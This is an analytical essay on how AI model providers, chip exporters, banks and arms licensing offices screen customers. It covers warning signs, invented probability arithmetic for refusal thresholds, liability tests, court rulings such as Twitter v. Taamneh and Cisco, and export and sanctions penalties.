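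Screening names against lists is quick, but a customer can evade it by changing its name. Kenyon (2026), in *For Compliance Teams*, relays a CBS News report on Chinese-owned companies in the United States that NVIDIA counts among its partners. One of them, in California, changed its name after its parent was blacklisted, and a search for the new name would have found nothing.

Knowledge of a forbidden use also bars a sale. A chip exporter that knows its customer will use the chips to design nuclear weapons cannot sell without a licence, even if the customer is open about it. The Arms Trade Treaty forbids a transfer if the exporting state knows the arms would be used to commit genocide. Banks also have an absolute rule about secrecy, since FATF's standards forbid anonymous accounts.

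### Signs that suspend a sale until the customer explains

An undisclosed parent company, a refusal to certify the end use and a payment from an unknown third party can all have innocent explanations, which an honest customer can usually give within a few days.

Under BIS's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, an exporter that is unsure who will ultimately own or use an order must resolve the doubt before going ahead. A bank cannot open a company's account until the company identifies its owners. An arms licensing office wants the end user's name before considering an application.

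A subsidiary whose parent is on the Entity List also belongs in this group while the Affiliates Rule is suspended. The law firm Blank Rome explains that the exporter should look for signs that the subsidiary will pass the goods to its parent. If the rule returns in January, majority ownership by a listed firm will bar the sale unless the exporter gets a licence. Sellers may struggle to apply the rule because, according to the law firm Parker Poe (2026), no commercial screening tool can add up the stakes of owners that appear on different lists.

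A buyer's refusal to certify the end use is a red flag for a chip exporter, and it normally stops an arms sale because the licensing office needs the certificate. Banks rely more on monitoring payments than on signed promises.

When someone other than the customer pays, the seller has to find out how the two are connected. A university may pay for its laboratory, or a parent company for its subsidiary. If 40 accounts with a model provider share one payment card, the cardholder could be a small employer or a relay that sells access to people the provider doesn't know. The provider could usually tell which by asking for the employer's name and staff list.

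The seller has to be able to check the explanation. The law firm MassPoint notes that under BIS's export-control advice to banks, a bank may not rely on a customer's assurances when it has reason to know they are false. BIS also recommends that banks check their customers, and sometimes their customers' customers, against lists of firms that have shipped sensitive goods to Russia since 2023. According to the consultancy K2 Integrity, BIS wants banks to make some checks during a transaction and others afterwards. A model provider could divide its checks similarly, holding up a request for a powerful hacking tool until the customer has answered, but letting an ordinary account run while it asks.

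### Signs that only raise scrutiny

A new company with a thin website and a virtual office may be a front or a start-up. BIS lists both features among its eleven chip red flags and doesn't rank them below an undisclosed parent, so an exporter of advanced chips has to resolve them too, though they are usually easier to resolve. BIS suggests asking new customers for a copy of their business licence, and a lease would show where the chips are going.

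An honest customer can resolve the warning signs in the previous group, for example by naming its parent company, but not the signs in this one. A young company cannot make itself older, so a seller that suspends every sale to a young company until the sign goes away will never sell to young companies.

Partial ownership can also be a warning sign. S-RM (2026), a consultancy, explains that under the suspended Affiliates Rule, a restricted company's large minority stake in the customer, or directors who sit on both companies' boards, would call for closer inquiry but would not automatically require a licence.

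| Effect | Export control | Banking | Arms trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bars the sale | Listed party or known forbidden use, unless the seller has a licence | Sanctioned customer; anonymous account | Embargoed destination; knowledge of planned atrocities |
| Suspends it | Undisclosed parent; refusal to attest | Undisclosed owner; payment from an unknown third party | Missing end-user certificate; order that the buyer's ministry does not confirm |
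| Raises scrutiny | New company; minority stake held by a listed firm | Cash-heavy business; nominee shareholders | Possible match with a watch list |

### A nine-month-old firm in Singapore

Suppose a nine-month-old Singapore firm wants bulk access to an American AI model. It says it processes documents for clients. Its address is a virtual office, and it will not name its parent company. It wants to buy through a reseller that keeps no logs, so nobody could later trace a prompt to its sender.

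Under company practice, whether to end the sale depends on the provider. Anthropic bars firms under Chinese control and cannot apply that rule without knowing the firm's parent, so it ought to refuse. But its published identity checks do not ask about owners, so the firm might pass them without disclosing its parent. OpenAI accepts Chinese-owned customers where it can enforce its safeguards and watch for distillation. The missing logs should therefore matter more to OpenAI than the unknown parent, and its policy suggests refusing the reseller but offering the firm a direct account that OpenAI can monitor. Google defended its own Singapore sales by citing terms of use that forbid distillation. The firm could easily accept those terms, so Google would sell if it relied on that defence alone.

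Export controls would probably not stop the sale, since the firm wants only hosted access. However, in its May 2025 guidance, BIS warned that Americans may need a licence to provide any support they know will help train an AI model for a company headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, if they also know the model will serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. A provider that knew the firm was distilling its model for that purpose could therefore need a licence without exporting anything, but here the provider knows only that the firm is secretive.

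Parker Poe reads the Affiliates Rule more broadly, as requiring sellers of cloud services and software subscriptions to trace ownership too. That reading is hard to reconcile with BIS's older opinions on hosted software. A model provider would be wise to get legal advice before the rule returns.

The conclusion on export controls would change if the firm ordered servers. The seller would need a licence to ship advanced chips to Singapore unless the firm had an American parent. If the firm still refused to name its parent, the seller would have to drop the order or send the facts to BIS.

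A bank would refuse the firm because it could not identify the owner, and would consider reporting the firm. The bank could not record a senior manager instead when the customer has an owner it won't name. It would not refuse the firm for being new, since banks open accounts for new companies every day. The reseller would also be a problem. Under FATF's standards, a bank may let a foreign bank's customers use its account directly only if it is satisfied that the foreign bank has checked them and can supply the details on request. A reseller with no logs could not meet that test.

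An arms licensing office would reject the application as incomplete because nobody has identified the end user. In the United States, the reseller would probably also have to register as a broker. If the firm then named its parent, the office would ask what the parent might do with the model and could still refuse a license.

The customer might have a legitimate reason for not disclosing its ownership. Parker Poe points out that Europe's data-protection law, the GDPR, and China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law may prohibit sellers from obtaining the ownership data that BIS wants. But the GDPR protects people, not companies, so it might excuse a refusal to name an individual shareholder, though it is unlikely to excuse a refusal to name a corporate parent. If a customer cites the Chinese law, that strongly suggests its parent is in China.

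### How signs add up

How much a sign should count depends on how often honest customers show it. Nobody has published such rates for AI customers, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose a provider has 100,000 customers, of which 100 are illicit, meaning that they hide a forbidden user or use, and 99,900 are honest. Suppose also that each of three warning signs appears in 60 per cent of illicit customers and 2 per cent of honest ones, and that within each group, having one sign doesn't change a customer's chance of having another.

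| Signs the customer shows | Illicit customers | Honest customers | Chance that the customer is illicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 60 | 1,998 | 3% |
| Two | 36 | 40 | 47% |
| Three | 21.6 | 0.8 | 96% |

A warning sign is 30 times as common among illicit customers (60 ÷ 2), but a customer who shows only one is still very probably honest, because honest customers are so much more numerous. The starting odds that a customer is illicit are 1 to 999, and each sign multiplies them by 30. After two signs the odds are 900 to 999, so the probability is 900 ÷ (900 + 999) ≈ 47 per cent.

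A seller that waits for all three signs will rarely refuse an honest customer, but it will miss 78 of the 100 illicit ones.

Each row includes customers who show at least the signs listed, whatever the other checks found. A check that finds nothing also lowers the chance that a customer is illicit. If the seller looks for all three signs and finds only one, that chance falls from 3 per cent to about 0.5 per cent. Sellers that record only the signs they find will therefore overestimate the danger from honest customers who show just one.

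### When the signs are not independent

Real signs often occur together. Young companies tend to use virtual offices because they cannot afford a lease. Suppose that half of the honest customers with a virtual office are also less than a year old, compared with three quarters of the illicit ones. Of the 60 illicit and 1,998 honest customers with a virtual office, 45 and 999 are then also new:

45 ÷ (45 + 999) ≈ 4.3 per cent

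The second sign raises the probability from 3 per cent to only 4.3 per cent, whereas an independent sign would have raised it to 47 per cent. A compliance officer who counts "new company", "virtual office" and "thin website" as three red flags may be counting the customer's small size three times.

Dependence between warning signs can also make them stronger evidence when they appear together. If illicit customers who hide their owners usually avoid logs as well, but honest firms that keep their owners private have no particular objection to logs, then a customer who shows both signs is more suspect than it would be if the signs were independent. The seller has to estimate how much more common the second sign is among illicit customers who show the first than among honest customers who do.

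The Singapore firm's age and virtual office together put the chance that it is illicit at 4.3 per cent. If 60 per cent of such illicit customers and 2 per cent of such honest ones refuse to name a parent, the firm's refusal raises that chance to about 57 per cent. If it had named its parent and the records had confirmed it, the chance would have fallen to under 2 per cent. Most of the difference comes from whether the firm names its parent, which the provider can ask by email before it considers the reseller.

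The share of illicit customers who show each sign will fall below 60 per cent once they learn which signs sellers look for. A front company can rent a real office and pay someone to write a website. If only 10 per cent of illicit customers still showed each sign, and honest customers showed it as often as before, a customer with three independent signs would have about an 11 per cent probability of being illicit. Sellers should therefore give more weight to signs that are expensive to remove, such as a data centre without enough electricity, than to signs that a customer can remove cheaply.

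### The point at which to refuse

A probability does not tell the seller what to do until it compares the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let *L* be the loss from refusing an honest customer, *H* the harm from serving an illicit one, and *p* the probability that this customer is illicit. Refusing causes an average loss of (1 − *p*) × *L*, because the refusal is a mistake only if the customer is honest. Serving causes an average harm of *p* × *H*. Refusal is the better choice when

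*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *L*

which rearranges to

*p* > *L* ÷ (*L* + *H*)

If serving an illicit customer does 20 times as much damage as wrongly refusing a legitimate one, a provider should refuse when the chance that the customer is illicit exceeds 1 ÷ 21, or about 5 per cent. Suppose the damage is $200,000 and the loss from a wrongful refusal is $10,000. With one warning sign, the chance is 3 per cent, so refusing costs about $9,700 on average and serving about $5,800, and the provider should serve the customer. With two independent signs, the chance is 47 per cent, so refusing costs about $5,300 and serving about $95,000, and the provider should refuse.

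Many signs should suspend a sale instead of ending it, because the provider can also ask the customer for an explanation before deciding. Suppose that, of the 60 illicit and 1,998 honest customers who show one sign, 80 per cent of the illicit ones and 5 per cent of the honest ones cannot give an explanation that the provider can check. Those who fail include 48 illicit and about 100 honest customers, so the probability that a customer in this group is illicit rises to 32 per cent, and the provider should refuse them. Among those who answer well, it drops to 0.6 per cent. The provider loses about 100 honest customers this way, compared with 1,998 if it refused everyone with the sign.

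A seller does not make this calculation for a listed customer, because parliaments and agencies have already weighed the harm. If the seller thinks the customer is probably harmless, it can only apply for a licence or support the customer's challenge to the listing.

### Why the bar should fall for dangerous capabilities

With *L* unchanged, the bar falls as the harm grows:

| Harm as a multiple of the loss | Refuse above | What this means for the invented customers |
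|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.8% | One sign is not enough, but two independent signs are |
| 200 | 0.5% | One unexplained sign is enough |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | Even a customer with no signs is above the bar |

In the last row, an ordinary customer starts at 0.1 per cent, ten times the bar. The provider therefore has to refuse until the customer gives it a reason to sell, for example through an interview, a reference from a known institution or an office visit. Anthropic and OpenAI already work this way with their most capable cybersecurity tools, and arms licensing also starts from refusal.

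The loss from a wrongful refusal can grow too. If a provider denies a hospital's security team a tool that finds software flaws, attackers may find the flaws first, and the hospital's patients will suffer some of the consequences. OpenAI's decision to admit more defenders than Anthropic did makes sense if that loss is large. But the bar depends on the ratio of the harm to the loss. If a new capability makes the harm 100 times greater and the loss ten times greater, the ratio in the first row rises from 20 to 200, and the bar still falls to 0.5 per cent.

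Two sales with the same probability of misuse may also call for different decisions, depending on how much of the harm monitoring could still prevent. A provider can stop spam by suspending the account, but it cannot take back instructions for making a pathogen once the customer has them.

### Refused buyers can use Chinese models

Refusing a sale may achieve little if the buyer can download a Chinese open-weight model the same day. *Silicon Valley divided over restricting Chinese AI* (Business Times, 2026) described new models from the Chinese start-ups Z.ai and Moonshot as rivals to American laboratories' models. *Cheaper, open and intelligent* (Chan and O'Brien, 2026) reported that Chinese models were winning users even in the United States because they are cheap and efficient. When the US government was considering a ban on them in July 2026, nearly 200 American start-ups objected that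 it would put hundreds of such companies out of business, according to *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI* (Constantin, 2026). *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge* (Kitson, 2026) relays a similar warning from CNBC about Washington's restrictions on American developers.

This objection changes the numbers, because *H* should count only the harm that the sale adds. If a refused customer could do 80 per cent of the damage with a model it can download, the sale adds only the other fifth. The harm then drops from 20 times the loss to four times, and the bar rises from about 5 per cent to 20 per cent. The loss, *L*, may also be larger, because an honest customer who moves to a Chinese model may not come back. Doubling it would raise the bar to 33 per cent. Sellers should therefore be slow to refuse customers who want ordinary document processing or customer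 service.

Even at 33 per cent, the provider should refuse the secretive Singapore firm, whose figure is about 57 per cent. The objection also fails where no substitute exists. The best open-weight models are some months behind the best American ones, so a customer who wants the newest hacking capability cannot get it by downloading one. A distiller is in a similar position, because it wants the stronger model's answers to improve its own. If the US agencies are right that Chinese developers have relied on distillation, sellers that serve distillers are helping to build the substitutes that later make refusals seem pointless.

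A better version of the objection, which also applies to rented chips, is that a provider can't monitor a customer it has refused. That is a good reason to keep a doubtful customer on a monitored account with limited capabilities, but it doesn't justify selling through a reseller without logs, since the provider couldn't monitor the customer there either.

### Honest firms with the wrong nationality

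Many warning signs concern China, but most Chinese-owned companies that want an AI model want it for ordinary work. Suppose that 100 of a provider's 100,000 customers are illicit, and that half of the illicit customers have a Chinese parent company, compared with 5 per cent of the honest ones. Then 50 illicit customers and 4,995 honest ones have a Chinese parent, so a customer with one has about a 1 per cent chance of being illicit. If the provider's threshold for refusing a sale is a 5 per cent chance, it should not refuse on that ground alone. Doing so would turn away about 100 honest firms for every illicit one.

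Flagging customers by nationality also harms the same people repeatedly. Several providers can flag the same honest engineer, whereas a random error in a fraud filter might inconvenience anyone once. Companies have misapplied export rules in a similar way. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 to settle Justice Department allegations that its export-compliance checks had discriminated against non-citizens it was hiring.

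If, as Anthropic argues, the danger is a parent company's control and not the customer's own intentions, the 1 per cent figure is irrelevant. The argument supports asking about the ultimate parent, but not treating an employee's passport or a founder's surname as a warning sign, because neither shows who controls the company.

A provider can reduce the unfairness by asking every bulk customer, whatever its country, who its parent company is, and by taking the answers into account in its decision. A Chinese-owned accountancy firm might accept closer monitoring in return for access. If the provider refuses, it should give the firm a reason and a person to appeal to. Alibaba can contest the listing of Apex through legal channels, but a small firm that fails a provider's private check may never learn which warning sign led to the refusal.

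These measures work less well for the most dangerous capabilities. When the threshold for refusal falls to 0.5 per cent, the 1 per cent chance attached to Chinese ownership is enough to refuse any customer without strong evidence in its favour. Many honest firms will have no such evidence, so the provider will refuse customers knowing that nearly all of them mean no harm.

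## How liability changes how hard firms look

A seller that turns away a doubtful customer loses the sale, but if it serves an illicit one, other people usually suffer most of the harm. A seller that considers only its own profits will therefore check too little unless the law makes it pay for some of that harm. How much the law changes its behaviour depends on the size and likelihood of the penalty, and on what the seller must have known to be liable.

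### What the seller must have known

| Test | The seller is liable if | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | It made the forbidden sale, whatever it knew | US civil penalties for unlicensed exports and for breaches of sanctions |
| Negligence | A reasonably careful seller would have found out | The proposed Remote Access Security Act |
| Failure to prevent | Someone acting for it committed the offence, and it lacked reasonable procedures | UK fraud offence |
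| Awareness of high probability | It realised that the forbidden fact was very likely | US export rules that require "knowledge" |
| Wilful blindness | It believed the fact was very likely and deliberately avoided confirming it | US patent law and many US criminal cases |
| Actual knowledge | It knew | The EU rule on unlisted cyber-surveillance products |

Suppose a California distributor ships servers to a data centre in Kuala Lumpur, and the real end user, hidden behind the named buyer, is a firm on the Entity List. BIS can seek a civil penalty even if the distributor believed the buyer's paperwork. A federal appeals court confirmed in *Iran Air v. Kugelman* (1993) that the agency need not prove knowledge to impose one. A criminal conviction is much harder to get, because prosecutors must show that the seller broke the rules wilfully.

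The distributor is strictly liable for its own shipment, but usually not for a later resale that the buyer kept secret. Strict liability also does not apply to the November 2026 control on remote access, so a deceived seller has a defence there that it would lack if it had shipped to a listed firm.

US sanctions matter more to model providers, because they cover services as well as goods and also carry strict civil liability. In 2023 Microsoft paid about $3 million to the Treasury and roughly $350,000 to BIS over software and services that reached sanctioned people and places, including Crimea and Iran. Many of the sales went through resellers, and Microsoft did not always find out who the final customers were. A model provider that unknowingly serves a sanctioned customer through a relay could face a similar claim.

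The leading American case on wilful blindness is *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011). Pentalpha, a Hong Kong company, copied a deep fryer made by the French firm SEB. It then hired a lawyer to look for patents its product might infringe, but did not tell the lawyer about the copying. The US Supreme Court held that a defendant is wilfully blind if it believes there is a high probability that a fact exists and takes deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. The Court treated Pentalpha's silence towards its lawyer as such a step.

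Under this test, a model provider would be wilfully blind if it suspected that a customer had a sanctioned parent and told staff to drop the ownership question from the form, but not if it had never wondered who owned the customer. The export-control definition of knowledge covers more sellers, because awareness of a high probability is enough without a deliberate step. Huneke, in *Trump's AI Plan Goes All in on Export Controls and Enforcement*, advises companies to reassess their risks against that full definition in a way they could later demonstrate to their boards or to officials.

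The negligence test in the pending Remote Access Security Act would go further still, since it requires no suspicion at all.

Britain takes a different approach to fraud. Since September 2025, a large company commits an offence if an employee, agent, subsidiary or anyone else providing services for it commits fraud intending to benefit the company. (A company is large if it meets at least two of three conditions: more than 250 employees, more than £36 million in turnover and more than £18 million in assets.) Prosecutors don't have to show that managers knew about the fraud. The company has a defence if it can prove it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud, or that it was reasonable to have none. Courts can impose an unlimited fine.

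The offence would rarely make a model provider liable for what its customers do, because a customer does not act on the provider's behalf. The provider might be liable if an authorised sales agent in London lied to buyers to win contracts for it, but it would not be liable if one of those buyers used the model to run a scam. Parliament could extend the offence to customers, but "reasonable procedures" would then need a definite meaning for a seller with millions of accounts.

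### When suppliers answered for their customers' acts

Prosecutors can also charge a supplier as its customer's accomplice. Frans van Anraat, a Dutch trader, sold Saddam Hussein's government more than 1,000 tonnes of thiodiglycol in the 1980s. Textile makers use this chemical, and van Anraat claimed he thought the Iraqis wanted it for that purpose. It is also an ingredient of mustard gas, which Iraq used against Iran and its own Kurdish population. In 2005 a court in The Hague convicted him of complicity in war crimes, and after appeals his sentence was sixteen and a half years. The courts acquitted him of complicity in genocide because prosecutors had not proved that he knew of the Iraqi leaders' genocidal intent.

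Van Anraat knew the customer's name and, the courts found, what the customer was making. A model provider would be in a comparable position if it kept serving a particular user after learning that the user was designing a chemical weapon. Its position would be very different if it knew only that some of its users probably want to do harm.

The US Supreme Court drew much the same line in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). An Islamic State gunman had killed 39 people in an Istanbul nightclub, and relatives of one victim sued Twitter, Google and Facebook for aiding the attack. They argued that the companies knew the group used their services and did too little to remove it. The Court unanimously rejected the claim because the companies had offered Islamic State the same service as everyone else, and nothing tied them closely enough to the attack.

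The ruling left some room for liability if a supplier provided routine services in an unusual way or if its goods were dangerous enough. The Court pointed to a 1943 case about a drug company that had mailed a doctor far more morphine than an ordinary practice could need. An ordinary chatbot subscription is like a Twitter account, but a hacking tool released only to approved customers is more like the morphine. A provider that ignored a front company's odd answers and approved it would have a weaker defence than Twitter's.

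In *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025), Mexico alleged that American gunmakers sold through wholesalers to dealers they knew were supplying drug cartels. A 2005 statute protects gunmakers from most such lawsuits unless they knowingly broke the law, so Mexico had to show that they had aided the dealers' illegal sales. The Supreme Court, again unanimously, held that it had not. The Court reasoned that knowing some dealers break the law and failing to police them amounted to indifference, not assistance, and that Mexico had not identified particular illegal sales the gunmakers had helped bring about.

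A model provider that knows some resellers serve forbidden users could make the same argument in a civil suit. The argument weakens once a government, a journalist or the provider's own security team has identified a particular reseller as one of them, because continuing to supply that reseller is then a choice about a known party. Neither ruling changes export control or sanctions rules, which have their own tests.

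The case closest to AI concerned surveillance. The plaintiffs in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cisco Systems, Inc., et al. v. Doe et al* (2026) practise Falun Gong, a religious movement that the Chinese government persecutes. They alleged that Cisco had aided torture, forced labour and other abuses by developing technology that let the authorities identify and arrest them. They sued under the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets foreigners sue in American federal courts over certain violations of international law. One plaintiff also sued two Cisco executives under the Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991.

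On 23 June 2026 the Court ruled 6–3 for Cisco. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote for the majority that creating new grounds to sue is a job for Congress, and that such lawsuits threaten to interfere with foreign policy. If courts cannot create a claim for the underlying abuse, nobody can be liable in such a suit for aiding it. The 1991 Act lets victims sue anyone who "subjects" them to torture, but the majority read that word as excluding people who only help the torturer.

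In *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe I* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court did not decide whether Cisco had done what the plaintiffs alleged. It also did not decide whether a supplier must intend the abuse or merely know of it. Cisco had asked that question, but the Court left it out when it granted review.

David Scheffer of the Council on Foreign Relations argues in *The Supreme Court's Cisco Ruling Clears the Way for U.S. Tech* that the decision "nullified any effective examination" of such claims under federal law. Cope (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Deals Final Blow to Corporate Human Rights Accountability*, sees it as the end of two decades in which the Court slowly weakened the 1789 statute. Hamilton (2026), in *Seeking Justice the Day After SCOTUS Killed the Alien Tort Statute*, is less pessimistic and argues that survivors still have other routes. Foreign courts are one, and in 2021 French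 judges opened formal investigations of executives at two surveillance companies, Amesys and Nexa, for complicity in torture in Libya and Egypt.

If an American AI company's model helps a foreign police force find dissidents, the victims are therefore unlikely to win a federal suit against the company under either statute. Most of the legal pressure on the company to look at a customer's conduct must come from governments.

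### Current and proposed penalties

US export law allows a fine for each violation, set at a fixed sum or a multiple of the deal's value, whichever is greater.

| Law | Maximum civil penalty per violation |
|---|---|
| Export controls, now | $374,474 or twice the value of the transaction |
| Sanctions, now | $377,700 or twice the value |
| Arms exports, now | $1,271,078 or twice the value |
| Export controls, as proposed | $1,200,000 or four times the value |

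The three current figures appear in Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Export Controls and Sanctions Regulatory Agencies Increase Civil Monetary Penalties* (2025). They still apply because a government shutdown kept officials from calculating the 2026 inflation adjustment, according to Baker McKenzie's *US Inflation Adjustment for Federal Civil Monetary Penalties Nixed for 2026*. Criminal penalties go up to $1 million and 20 years in prison per violation, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Penalties* notes that the agency can also deny a violator its export privileges. For a company that depends on selling chips abroad, losing those privileges could cost more than any fine.

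The U.S. House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a bill containing the proposed increase by 44 votes to 0 on 22 April, according to its *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026). Senators John Kennedy and Andy Kim proposed the same figures in the Senate, and BillTrack50's *US S4883* (2026) lists a Senate bill to that effect as introduced on 24 June and sent to committee. In September, CSIS still described higher fines as pending.

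In February, David Peters, who runs export enforcement at BIS, asked Congress for tougher penalties, saying the existing ones were not enough to deter violators or create a culture of compliance (Peters 2026, *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*). Two weeks earlier, the agency had announced a $252 million settlement with Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, for exports to a company on the Entity List. That was the statutory maximum of twice the value of the transactions, which were therefore worth about $126 million. Under the proposed law, the maximum would have been about $504 million.

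Because the formula is based on the value of the sale and not on the profit, small resellers at the end of the chain risk more, relative to what they earn, than the chip designer at the top. A distributor that earns $1 million on a $20 million order risks a $40 million penalty, while a designer that earns the same $1 million on a $2 million order risks $4 million. Officials can raise the total for either by charging several violations over one sale.

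A large penalty deters little if nobody discovers the sale. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *FY2025 BIS Annual Report* describes an 18-fold rise in penalties from about $16 million in 2024, but a few big cases can produce such a jump, and the report does not measure how many violations go unnoticed. Peters told Congress that the volume of violations "plainly" outpaces the agency's resources. Torres Trade Law reports that the administration wants to raise BIS's enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million in fiscal year 2027 and add 370 enforcement staff. At its April meeting, the House committee also approved rewards for whistleblowers and a ten-year limit for bringing export cases, up from the usual five. Whistleblower rewards may help most in cases like Cadence's, in which many employees knew what their colleagues were hiding.

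### The arithmetic of checking

Suppose a firm stands to make $1 million on a sale, and there is a 10 per cent chance that the buyer is forbidden. If the buyer is forbidden, there is a 30 per cent chance that the sale is discovered and the firm pays a $20 million penalty. The firm can run a $50,000 check that catches 80 per cent of forbidden buyers. These numbers are invented.

Under strict liability, a firm that doesn't check faces an average penalty of

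0.10 × 0.30 × $20 million = $0.6 million

A firm that checks its buyers spends $0.05 million on the check. It also loses the profit on the forbidden buyers it catches, which averages 0.08 × $1 million = $0.08 million. It still risks a penalty for the 2 per cent of buyers who are forbidden and get past the check, which averages 0.02 × 0.30 × $20 million = $0.12 million. The total is $0.25 million.

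If the law punishes only actual knowledge, a firm that doesn't check owes nothing, because it never knows a sale is forbidden. A firm that checks loses $0.13 million, which covers the check and the forbidden sales it gives up. Under a should-have-asked rule, which punishes a firm only if it failed to make a reasonable inquiry, the cost of not checking is again $0.6 million. Checking still costs $0.13 million, because a firm that made a reasonable inquiry isn't liable for the buyers who fooled it.

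| Rule | Cost of not checking | Cost of checking |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $0.6m | $0.25m |
| Actual knowledge only | $0 | $0.13m |
| Should have asked | $0.6m | $0.13m |

Ignorance costs the firm less than checking only under the actual-knowledge rule. Checking leaves the firm $0.47 million better off under the should-have-asked rule, compared with $0.35 million under strict liability. But the should-have-asked rule gives the firm no reason to check beyond what is legally reasonable. Suppose a further $20,000 would catch half of the forbidden buyers who slip through. Under strict liability, the firm would save $60,000 in expected penalties and lose $10,000 in profit, for a net gain of $30,000 after paying for the extra check. Under the should-have-asked rule, it would lose $30,000, the cost of the check plus the lost profit. Strict liability therefore suits cases where the seller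 knows better than any regulator which checks work, while a should-have-asked rule depends on officials who can define a reasonable inquiry and keep that definition up to date.

The answer also changes with the assumptions. Even under strict liability, not checking becomes the cheaper choice if the chance of exposure falls below about 8 per cent or the penalty falls below about $5.4 million. For the chip designer with a $2 million order, the maximum penalty is $4 million under the current formula and would be $8 million under the proposed one, so in this example the bill would change its decision. If the chance that the buyer is forbidden is below 1.25 per cent, the $50,000 check isn't worth buying. That is a good reason to screen ordinary customers cheaply and save the expensive checks for those who show red flags.

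### Checks that create evidence

The legal scholar Jennifer Arlen pointed out in 1994 that under strict liability, a company that polices itself prevents some offences but makes the rest easier for the government to discover, because the company now has files, emails and witnesses. If the added risk of discovery is large enough, the company may do better by policing itself less.

In the example, this doesn't happen with the good check. Even if the paperwork made exposure certain, checking would cost $0.53 million, still less than $0.6 million. A poor check is different. Suppose that it costs the same $50,000 but catches only 30 per cent of forbidden buyers. If the chance of exposure stayed at 30 per cent, the firm would pay $0.5 million in total, and the check would barely be worthwhile. If the records raised that chance to 50 per cent, the total would be

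$0.05 million + $0.03 million + (0.07 × 0.50 × $20 million) = $0.78 million

and the firm would save money by not checking. Arlen's problem is therefore worst for the kind of check that collects suspicious facts without resolving them, such as a form that asks about owners and that nobody reads.

Officials address this by reducing penalties for companies that have sound compliance programmes or report their own violations. If the penalty in the poor-check example were halved, the total would drop to $0.43 million, and checking would again save the company money. The Treasury does roughly this with sanctions. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export and Sanctions Penalties Increased*, the base penalty for a self-disclosed violation is half the transaction's value, up to a cap, if the case is not egregious, and half the statutory maximum if it is. The reduction can be large. In 2023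 Microsoft, which had disclosed its own violations, settled with the Treasury for about $3 million, when the maximum penalty was more than $400 million.

BIS takes a similar approach. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Higher Penalties, Other Measures Seek to Incentivize Export Compliance* describes a policy of settling some less serious cases with no fine if the company agrees to training and better controls. Mondaq's *BIS's 2026 Enforcement Agenda Takes Shape* (2026) concludes that prompt disclosure can still earn real credit in cases about semiconductors and China. It contrasts this with the case of Applied Materials, which paid the maximum penalty.

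A penalty reduction works only if companies can predict it and officials can tell a working compliance programme from one that exists only on paper. Michael Ford, a trade consultant, writes that companies must now demonstrate that their programmes are effective, and gives the example of Bosch, which BIS fined about $36 million in July because two subsidiaries had exported sensor products and software to Huawei, a company on the Entity List. BIS also fined Exyte Management $1.5 million for failing to prevent transfers to listed companies within a foreign country. The Exyte fine is much closer to the British idea of liability for failing to prevent an offence than to punishing a firm for its own forbidden sale.

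An actual-knowledge rule creates a worse form of Arlen's problem. Discounting penalties can't fix it, because a firm with no records starts with no liability and so has no penalty to reduce.

### What fines did to banks

Banks have long faced heavy penalties for missing money laundering, and they have responded by filing more reports as well as by checking better. The economist Előd Takáts modelled what happens when regulators fine banks for failing to report money laundering but don't penalize useless reports. As the fine rises, banks start reporting transactions that are less suspicious. Investigators can't read everything, so they miss important reports, and the government learns less even though it receives more reports. Takáts called this "crying wolf" and found American data consistent with it. Reports multiplied as fines increased, while money-laundering prosecutions fell.

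A model provider with a duty to report would face the same temptation. Suppose that a report costs $200 to file, and that an unreported offender has a 30 per cent chance of being discovered. With a $50,000 fine, the provider saves money by reporting any customer whose chance of being illicit exceeds 200 ÷ (0.30 × 50,000), or about 1.3 per cent. With a $1 million fine, the threshold drops to about 0.07 per cent. If one customer in 1,000 is illicit, the provider could then justify reporting every customer without checking any of them first. The reports would name every offender, but they would also name every other customer, so they wouldn't help the government tell them apart.

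Takáts proposed lower fines and a fee for each report. A fee would make a provider think before filing, but it would be odd to charge a company for telling the government about a possible weapons project. For AI, narrow rules on what to report would probably be easier to defend.

Banks also responded by de-risking. In December 2012 HSBC agreed to pay $1.9 billion over failures that had let Mexican drug cartels launder money. The next year Barclays gave notice to about 250 money-transfer firms. One of them, Dahabshiil, carried money from Somalis abroad to their families in a country with almost no banks, and it kept its account temporarily by winning a court order. The timing suggests that Barclays had learned from HSBC's settlement, but doesn't prove it.

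A 2018 survey by the GAO gives more direct evidence. It estimated that 80 per cent of banks near the US border with Mexico had limited accounts for high-risk customers, or not offered them, because those customers attracted closer regulatory oversight. Banks had other reasons to leave some markets. Many of these accounts earned little, so even a modest increase in the cost of checking could make them unprofitable. But the theory also predicts that firms will drop customers who bring in too little profit. In the example above, a firm that could find no useful check would compare an expected penalty of $0.6 million with an expected profit of $1 million and keep selling. If the profit were $0.3 million, it would stop selling to the whole class, including the nine-tenths who are honest.

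De-risking can also make customers harder to see. A money-transfer firm that loses its account may move to a bank that asks fewer questions, or carry cash. Fines also don't guarantee that firms that stay in the business will look closely at their customers. TD Bank held down its compliance budget even after seeing many competitors pay large penalties. The eCFR lists general penalties of $71,545 to $286,184 for wilful violations, which look trivial for a bank of its size. Penalties reach the billions only because violations can accumulate daily, so a bank with a short planning horizon gets little warning.

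### How AI companies have responded

AI companies don't publish what they spend on checking customers, and no public study has measured how the threat of liability changes that spending. Researchers can still compare how firms behave with and without that threat.

Chip sellers face penalties, and the reported halt in server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries after the November 2026 rule looks much like de-risking. Sellers stopped serving whole countries before anyone could have examined each customer in them, though some of the halt may be a pause while companies learn the new requirements and apply for licences.

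Model providers have no general duty to trace a customer's owners. Anthropic adopted its ownership ban anyway, at its own expense, so liability can't be the only reason a company checks who owns its customers. Anthropic responded to the June 2026 nationality order by withdrawing hosted models from everyone, which was something like de-risking.
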